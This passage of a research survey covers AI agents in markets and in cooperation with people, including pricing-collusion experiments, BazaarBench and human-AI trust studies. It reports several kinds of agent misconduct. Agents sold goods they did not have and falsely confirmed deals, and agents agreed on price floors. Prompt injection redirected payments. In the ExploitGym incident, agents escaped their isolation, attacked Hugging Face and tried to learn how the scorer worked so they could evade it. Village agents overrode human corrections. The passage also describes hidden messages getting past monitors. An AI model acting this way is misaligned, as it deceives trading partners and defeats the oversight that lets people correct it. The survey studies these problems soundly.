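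In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants' tendency to accept the first offer was part of the cause. Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which usually gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage, 4.5-fold, occurred when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from cooking better or charging less.

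These results come from 2025 models, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards the first option in AI shoppers. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them in random order. Businesses would no longer gain from responding quickly, but an assistant that always picked the first offer would then be picking one at random for its customer, so assistants also have to learn to compare offers.

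Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections (hidden or disguised instructions to the customer's agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o or either of two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business.

Sellers' agents are vulnerable too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a selling agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

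### Better agents in Project Deal and Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded for a week without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

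This was one of four parallel runs of the market. In two, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants made about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

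People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people and such small sums, the study could have missed some real dissatisfaction. But a user who sees only the final price cannot know that a better agent would have got $65.

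Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices or its chance of a sale. A user with a weaker model therefore could not make up for the model's weakness with tougher instructions.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the comparison with tighter controls. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again influenced negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

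The main problem in Project Swap was that agents knew too little about their users, and negotiating better cannot help much if an agent is trying to get the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would average 50%.

### Cheating in BazaarBench

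Both of Anthropic's markets involved colleagues trading under friendly conditions. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market among strangers, running three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. One of five models then controlled 20 agents in each market for another week, under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or instructions to exploit other traders.

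All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers even under ordinary instructions, and did so more often under deadline pressure. In some deals, both sides confirmed completion even though the item was missing or its condition had been overstated. The share of sellers' agreed deals that ended this way rose from 15.4% to 33.4% with instructions to exploit others, and reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4.

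Agents told to exploit others also earned more, averaging $33 a week compared with $20 under ordinary instructions, mostly by selling goods they never had. Instructions therefore mattered much more here than in Project Deal, where participants could ask for tough bargaining but had to hand over real goods.

Part of the problem was the marketplace, where Wang and colleagues deliberately left sellers to keep track of their own promises, as many real second-hand sites do. An electronic institution could stop double promises by reserving an item as soon as its seller accepted an offer. It could also remove most of the profit from taking payment and sending nothing by holding the buyer's money until the item arrived. Neither rule would settle a dispute over whether a phone is in "good" or "like new" condition.

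### Legal institutions for agent markets

Hadfield and Koh ask which laws and public bodies markets of AI agents would need. Human markets depend on contract and property law, courts, and official registration of people and companies. Agents have no equivalent registration. Hadfield and Koh also expect it to become harder to hold operators liable as users give agents broader instructions, such as "make $1 million".

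Market designers also have to decide how long to keep records of agents' past behaviour. A permanent record deters cheating, but it can also exclude an agent permanently after one accident and steer all business to a few established agents. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and of restricting some agents to approved platforms.

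Regulators would need information that developers now keep secret. Regulators can test a car without seeing how the factory works, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating an advanced AI model also requires access to its training data and methods. Governments do not yet know which rules they want, so they cannot easily specify what companies must disclose.

Bargaining may need rules too, because owners can choose how stubborn their agents are. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $60. If only the seller's agent refuses to go below $55, the seller gets most of the benefit. If the buyer's agent also refuses to go above $45, there is no sale, and the two lose the $20 they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom". *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about the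 related problem of how to defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Inequality, instability and human control

The case for agent markets is that they can arrange worthwhile trades that people would never have found time for. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service. *Diagon* (2026) compared a market where agents could hire each other with one where every agent did its own work. Trade raised the surplus per completed task (its value minus computing costs) to 1.58 times the level without trade and narrowed the wealth gap between agents. However, 14% of adequate work was underpaid.

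Widely available agents could also protect consumers. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that they could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate with companies that now hold most of the information.

A user with more money can buy a better agent, and that agent can then earn the user more money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users lost significant amounts of money when their agents negotiated against stronger ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would protect weaker agents from stronger ones but leave them with fewer trading partners.

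The inequality objection has the best experimental support. It justifies common prices and good basic agents more than it justifies banning agent markets, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may still be better off than one who never finds a buyer.

There is much less evidence on instability. It comes mainly from the history of financial trading, because none of these experiments tested whether a crash among agents would spread to the human economy. This lack of evidence is a reason to begin with small pilots and limited budgets, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend.

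Human control conflicts most directly with the purpose of delegating. A user who insists on approving each purchase may lose scarce items to agents that can accept at once. But in Project Deal, where nobody could intervene, one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. A marketplace could ease this conflict by reserving an item for an hour after the agents agree, so that both users have time to cancel.

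## Collusion, imitation and shared error among agents

When agents trade for people, markets work only if sellers compete. If the sellers' agents cooperate, their owners gain at the buyers' expense. Agents can also make the same harmful choice without cooperating, because they copy each other or run on the same model.

### Three tests for unwanted cooperation

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem", and notes that the boundary depends on the context. Three questions help to locate it: who the cooperation harms, whether the agents' principals authorised it, and whether the parties should have been acting independently.

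Suppose the agents of three shops agree never to sell a kettle for less than $30. Buyers pay more as a result, and competition law requires shops to set their prices independently. Even if the shops' owners authorised the agreement, that does not excuse it, because they cannot consent for the buyers.

Suppose cars from rival makers warn each other about ice on a bridge. The warnings harm nobody. The makers compete for customers, but there is no reason to make each car discover the ice for itself. Few owners will have approved these particular messages, though nearly all would if asked. The coordination could become objectionable if the cars also began sending each other down a quiet residential street, because the residents would have to live with the extra traffic.

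The hardest case is a harmful order. Suppose a manager tells five agents to delete a factory's safety records before an inspection, and all five decline. If each refuses on its own judgement, they are not cooperating, and the public benefits. If they first agree to act as a bloc, the tests conflict. The public still benefits, but no principal has authorised the pact, and agents that can jointly refuse this order can also refuse a legitimate one, such as an order to shut down. The pact is worse if one of the five was assigned to check the others. In a safer design, each agent refuses openly and reports the order to someone with authority over the manager, without seeking the other agents' agreement.

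Principals cannot foresee every useful exchange between agents, so a lack of authorisation is weaker evidence of collusion than harm to outsiders or lost independence. It is still a good reason to ask the principals about the exchange.

### Price floors in Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic described a game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents that could message each other privately began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

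A simplified market shows why such an agreement can last. Suppose 90 buyers each buy one unit per round from the cheapest seller, and three sellers, whose costs are 10 per unit, agree to charge 14. Each sells 30 units and earns 120 per round. A seller that charges 13.99 takes all 90 buyers and earns almost 360, but if the others then cut their prices to 10 for good, it earns nothing afterwards. If the probability of another round is always δ, a seller that keeps to the agreement can expect to earn 120/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 360 when δ is at least 2/3. For *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, or 7/8 for eight sellers.

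The same reasoning supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repeated meetings and visible records therefore help sellers keep prices high, just as they help users of a shared API limit their use. Idowu and colleagues add that collusion is easier when there are few parties and newcomers struggle to enter.

Anthropic also removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public board where they listed their goods. Hammond and colleagues describe the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they do not. Anthropic counts the price matching as collusion, but identical prices alone would not prove it. The size of the margin is better evidence, because fierce competition among sellers with equal costs also leads to a single price, at or just above 10.

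Some evidence of this kind comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in markets with any competition.

### Sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether public rules and penalties could prevent tacit collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to produce. Producing more of a product lowered its price. Each firm could see the quantities, prices and profits from up to 30 past rounds.

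Firms can collude in such a market by each making only one product. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, on which this one was based, a product's price was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity of that product. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the firms differed in which product was cheaper to make. If the firms compete, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

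As with the fishing bans, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, about 356 per round here. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 in this example, so it would deter a firm that expected to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. For repeat offenders, the fine rose to 75% and then 100% of profit, and at 100% a 20% chance of being fined would be enough.

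The researchers compared three versions of the market. One had no rules against collusion, and another added a written ban to each agent's prompt. The third had a "governance graph", a public, machine-readable document that listed a firm's possible statuses (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move it from one to another. One program checked the market for suspicious patterns, and another applied the listed penalties. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

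GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the other two models. This gave six pairings and 90 runs for each version. The researchers scored collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
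| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without it. The sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings, but reading the rules was usually not enough to make the agents comply. The programs acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total.

Buyers may have gained less than the scores suggest. The score measures how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, and the monitoring program checked for the same two patterns. Two firms that each made a little of both products could get a low score while restricting output and keeping prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests collusion became less profitable, but the fines may account for part of the fall. Comparing the prices that buyers paid would be a stronger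 test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face. They were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and came from the group of about 1,200 that had got around their isolation and shared a message board. This cooperation fails all three tests because it harmed Hugging Face, OpenAI had not authorised the agents to work together, and the benchmark required them to work separately.

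Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents' main motive was to learn how their tasks were scored, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Within hours, some had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They therefore hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

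Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Another agent had assigned 25 of them to the attack, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

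In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security video of the theft. In this case there was no such video. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading the records, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

The agents certainly helped each other do things they could not have done alone, but it is harder to say how far they changed each other's behaviour. After one agent showed that the attack could work, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned that "peers doing it. We should continue." Others took risks that could only benefit the group. Some ended their own runs early to send back information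 about the scoring, sometimes after other agents pressured them.

Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on the board were not typical. They may have used their peers' behaviour to justify something they were inclined to do anyway. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same internal model, so they might have reacted to the opportunity the same way without any persuasion.

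The agents that sacrificed their own runs are better evidence of peer influence, because they had little to gain. But several believed they had already ruined their chances, and OpenAI had trained some agents to take orders from others. A proper test would give the same impossible tasks to two groups of agents and let only one group see the board.

Agents could also restrain each other. When one agent asked the board whether to email a researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright to take part and found none that tried to alert a human.

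### Telling collusion from imitation and shared error

Agents collude when they coordinate their actions and each expects the others to respond if it deviates. Agents imitate when they copy what they see others do, without any agreement. Agents share an error when a common cause, such as the same model or the same misleading document, leads each of them to make the same mistake separately.

These can look identical in a log of the agents' actions. Idowu and colleagues regard telling coordination from mere correlation as the fundamental problem in monitoring agents for collusion. They suggest replaying events under changed conditions, for example with some communication removed. An auditor who found several agents charging the same high price could try two such changes:

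| | The agents can no longer observe each other | The auditor makes one agent cut its price |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The common price tends to break down | The others retaliate or try to restore the agreement |
| Imitation | The common price tends to break down | The others copy the cut |
| Shared error | The common price remains | The others carry on as before |

Collusion will be harder to identify in real cases. A competitive seller would also respond to a price cut, so the auditor has to check whether the other agents are protecting their sales or punishing the agent that cut its price. Near copies of one model might also keep prices high without observing each other, because each predicts that the others will reason the same way.

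Anthropic's experiments include examples of shared tendencies among agents. Thirty agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name. In a writing workshop, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, though Anthropic hadn't suggested a subject. Duplicate names are only a nuisance, but the same tendency could lead many agents to make the same bad investment or overlook the same software flaw.

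In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automated requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000.

Anthropic attributes this failure to agents behaving alike, but it also resembles the social dilemma over the shared API, because an agent that asked only once might have lost its place to agents that kept asking. A more varied group might have taken longer to flood the system, but each agent would still have had a reason to keep asking. Limiting each agent's requests would address that incentive directly.

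### What a second opinion is worth

Shared error makes extra opinions less valuable. Suppose *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their forecasts then reduces random error only as much as averaging the forecasts of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. By this formula, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated prediction market, ten honest agents were right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

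Groups can also go wrong when their members know different things. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Kim and Lee. All four know the same three points in Kim's favour, and each also knows a different point in Lee's favour. If the points are equally important, Lee is the better candidate, with four points to Kim's three. But each agent sees three points for Kim and one for Lee. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

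Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems in which the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, and had each agent vote after a discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had the information they needed but failed to combine it, a mistake that groups of people also make.

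Telling agents to be less trusting would help them handle a lying source but make the group votes worse. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. To do well, the agent had to doubt a source that contradicted the others, whereas in the group votes it had to listen to a lone dissenter.

### Mixed models

Using models from different companies may reduce shared error less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

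This probably understates the benefit of mixing models. If three excellent forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have the same error, although none has made a mistake. Part of the correlation therefore comes from surprising events, and no choice of models could remove that part.

The evidence on whether differences between agents reduce collusion is also mixed. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market without rules, pairs of different models averaged a collusion score of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents generally weakened tacit price-fixing, but that a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

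Mixing models can also disrupt useful cooperation. In Hammond and colleagues' experiment, the two driving models blocked an emergency vehicle because they had learned different conventions in training. Agents that have to coordinate their actions may do better if they use the same model, or at least follow a shared rule.

The case for variety is stronger for monitors. Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Wijk and colleagues could not fully follow this advice because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the enormous volume of records. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

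### Independent first judgements

Törnberg proposes that reviewers give their views before seeing anyone else's. This keeps them from copying one another, but it does less to prevent shared error, because copies of one model can make the same mistake independently. In the choice between Kim and Lee, agents voting this way would all choose the wrong candidate. Each agent should therefore record the facts it has along with its verdict before seeing the others' answers, so that the group can see which facts only one member knew.

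Sealed bids can make collusion harder to sustain in markets. Idowu and colleagues explain that in an open auction, cartel members can see at once if one of them breaks the agreement, and can punish that member. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others and win before they find out.

Keeping agents independent can limit what they find, as Anthropic's work on finding security flaws illustrates. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on assigned sections found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

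The gap between the group and the separate agents overstates the advantage of cooperation, because about half of the flaws the group found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. Where both searched the same sections, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the computation they used. But the agents with a forum also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which isolated agents could not do as a team. Since the two methods found mostly different flaws, a company could start with separate searches and then let the agents share their results.

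### Open channels

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, which might have prevented the flood of job requests. But in the pricing game, the agents used a private channel to agree on price floors and a public board to match prices. Whether an open channel helps depends on who can read it and what agents can say there.

Idowu and colleagues cite the example of container shipping companies that announced future price increases in public, which let each company signal its plans to its rivals. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, but did not fine them. A marketplace for agents could similarly show competitors only delayed price averages, while sending full price records to a regulator immediately. But buyers need to see current prices, so a seller's agent could see them too by posing as a buyer.

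Reading agents' messages will not reveal everything they communicate. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages despite an equally capable monitor in 26% of attempts. Models have since improved greatly as both senders and monitors, so the figure shows only that the problem is real.

A marketplace can also reward agents for reporting collusion. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for the first agent to report an agreement, with smaller rewards for later reports. But agents might accuse innocent rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward, so somebody has to verify each report. Agents also need somewhere to send their reports. In the Hugging Face attack, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and some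 of them saw no easy way to do it.

Heavy penalties can also discourage useful cooperation. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, one warning sign was firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time. Honest firms would do this too if the price of a raw material rose. If agents risk a fine whenever they act alike, they may avoid harmless contact or add pointless variation to their decisions.

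Limiting what agents can say to each other may work better than banning contact. For example, robotaxis from rival makers could use a channel that accepts only a type of hazard, a place and a time. They could still warn each other about ice on a bridge, but would find it much harder to negotiate fares.

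## Cooperation between AI agents and people

Robotaxis can cooperate with each other over a channel that carries only hazard warnings. But people ask for reasons, change their minds, and sometimes treat a machine worse than they would treat a person who behaved the same way. Agents that deal with people therefore need additional design principles.

### Four relations

An agent at a medical clinic could relate to people in any of four ways. It assists a patient if it helps her prepare questions for the doctor. It represents her if it asks the clinic for an appointment on her behalf. It is a peer in a mixed group if it manages the waiting list with two receptionists. It mediates if it proposes a swap when two patients want the same appointment, though unlike a game-theoretic mediator, it only suggests terms.

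Cooperation requires disclosure, legible intentions, a chance to refuse or correct the agent, and repair after failures. What these mean in practice depends on the relation:

| The agent | Disclosure | Legible intentions | Refusal or correction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | What it can and cannot do | What it will do next, and why | The user can stop or redirect it | It reverses the step or explains how to |
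| Represents a person | That it is an AI, and whom it acts for | What it wants and what it may agree to | The other side can ask for the human, and the user can withdraw its authority | The user makes good on a mistaken promise |
| Works as a peer | Which member of the group is an AI | Which tasks it has taken on | People in the group can overrule it | It corrects the shared records as well as its own work |
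| Mediates between people | Who runs it and who pays for it | How it weighed the two sides | Either side can reject its proposal | Either side can reopen a settlement that rested on an error |

Correction is especially difficult in groups, because agents can support each other against a human. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents built on various companies' models pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, they took this as gaslighting, because their logs recorded that they had all searched for it.

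In a game about finding saboteurs, the agents voted out a member that had malfunctioned. An administrator explained that the cause was a technical fault, but the agents let their vote stand, and one noted in its memory that the member had lied about the fault. For people to have the final say in a group with AI agents, they need powers that do not depend on persuading the agents, such as the ability to edit the group's records.

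The Village also shows a risk of letting agents represent people or projects. Its agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and one charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the refusal as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other charities that Heifer's staff were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. The recipients needed a way to check this claim with Heifer, and knowing that the sender was an AI would not have helped them much.

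### Fourteen principles for agents and their users

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, derived 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. They sort the principles by when they apply:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations. 2. Make the agent only as humanlike as the task requires. 3. Establish what kind of relationship it offers, such as assistant or companion. |
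| During interaction | 4. Let control shift between user and agent as the task and its risks change. 5. Make the agent's intentions visible, in as much detail as the user needs. 6. Use social cues such as warmth, but guard against excessive trust. 7. Interrupt the user only when the matter is urgent enough. |
| Over time | 8. Adapt to the user's current behaviour and level of trust. 9. Remember the user's goals and values as well as past actions. 10. Prevent unhealthy dependency. 11. Behave consistently. |
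| When things go wrong | 12. Share the work of repair between user and agent. 13. Match the recovery to the type of failure. 14. Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake. |

The eleventh principle ranks consistency above accuracy, because people can adjust to an agent that always makes the same mistake but not to one whose mistakes are random. The twelfth rests mainly on a single study, in which chatbot users preferred to share the effort of fixing misunderstandings with the chatbot rather than leave it all to one of them.

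Three evaluators then rated nine systems on each principle that applied, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged 1.14, Claude's chat version 0.64 and Claude Code 0.43. Four systems had negative averages: the companion service Character.ai (−0.36), the academic search engine Consensus (−0.31), the personal finance agent Pine AI (−0.25) and the mental health chatbot Ash (−0.20). The other two systems were Claude Design and the general-purpose agent Manus.

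The systems did worst at preventing unhealthy dependency, averaging −1.22. They also scored poorly on establishing the kind of relationship (−0.67) and on remembering users' goals and values (−0.50). Zhu and colleagues conclude that current agents handle a single session better than a long relationship.

The ranking is rough because each rating came from only one evaluator. The low score for dependency is more informative than the gap between two versions of Claude. Failures were also hard to observe in a short test, and the principle of matching recovery to the type of failure applied to only four of the nine systems.

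Much of the underlying research predates language-model agents, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the principles reflect the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever technology the agent uses. This seems right for principles about setting expectations or sharing control. It is less certain for those about social behaviour, because people have treated machines quite differently once the machines could hold a conversation.

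All 14 principles concern an agent and its user. They give little guidance on what an agent owes the receptionist it calls or the other patients on the waiting list.

### How people treat machine partners

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful towards machines, a medium to large difference. They also felt less guilt and acted less morally towards machines. But they were just as willing to take a risk by relying on a machine, and performed tasks just as well with one.

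People may therefore trust a machine to do its part while feeling little obligation to do their own. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes a machine's response to a person's action from the person's interpretation of that response as a sign of social obligation. A machine that plays tit-for-tat can leave people worse off for defecting without making them feel that they have let it down.

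Conversation seems to reduce the penalty. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) paired people with a learning algorithm called S# in five repeated games. Adding simple pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to the level of human pairs. A later study, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, reports that S# without messages often failed to establish cooperation with people, although it cooperated much better with machines like itself.

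Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with a modern language model. In their experiment, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Most knew they were playing GPT-5.2, while one group played other people. The participants cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| Partner and communication | People | Cooperation |
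|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | about 77% |

One conversation per game was enough, probably because GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which left little for later conversations to repair. The gap between human and AI partners shrank with experience, and in the last three games it could have been due to chance.

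The results show no machine penalty when people can talk, but they do not establish that talking removed such a penalty, because no human pairs played without chat. The participants without chat also came from a different university from those who chatted with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect this difference to matter, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

When participants played with people, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40%, while 15% cooperated unconditionally. When they played with GPT-5.2 with the same chat, 40% seemed to cooperate unconditionally and nobody seemed to use tit-for-tat. These estimates are uncertain because a tit-for-tat player whose partner never defects looks the same as an unconditional cooperator. Unconditional cooperation may suit a partner as cooperative as GPT-5.2, but an agent built to exploit people could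 take advantage of it.

An agent can win people's cooperation without being as generous as possible. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave agents selfish, altruistic or fair personas in social dilemmas with communication. Only the fair agents overcame the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. A later version of the study, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, reports 1,152 participants.

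The label "AI" may matter less in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. The fourth member of each group was a simple program, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Each member could contribute up to 100 tokens per round. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all, although the researchers had predicted that people would contribute less alongside an "AI".

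It also made little difference whether the program gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who was responsible for it. Publishing only totals may therefore help a mixed group avoid prejudice against its AI members, but it also makes free-riding by any member hard to notice.

### The cost of disclosure

If people treat machines worse, an agent may achieve more cooperation by passing as human. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, measured this effect with 698 people, who each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half were paired with a person and half with a learning algorithm. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

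The algorithm was slightly better than people at getting participants to cooperate (46% of the time, compared with 41% for people). But participants cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed that their partner was a machine, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. The difference lasted for all 50 rounds. Telling a further 190 people that they would do better if they treated the machine as a human had no effect.

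Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that an agent cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking reveals that it is a machine. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy of deception. The researchers compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but a screen openly hides who is playing, while a machine posing as a human creates a false belief.

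More recent work suggests that disclosure may be a disadvantage only at first. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, two candidates answered a question, and another player then chose whether to keep 10 points or give them to one of the candidates. The chosen candidate received three times as many points and decided how many to return. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average, compared with 11 for the human candidates.

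When the researchers hid which candidates were bots, players chose bots and humans about equally often. They gave humans some of the credit for the bots' generosity and blamed bots for some of the humans' selfishness. When the researchers labelled the bots, players at first avoided them, choosing bots 36% of the time and humans 53%. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

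In a longer version with 18 rounds, bots eventually overtook humans even without labels, but players who could not tell bots from humans increasingly kept their points. Hiding the agents' identity therefore reduced cooperation in the long run. Disclosure also had drawbacks for people. In the shorter labelled games, human candidates responded to the competition by returning less, and in the longer ones they earned less in the second half.

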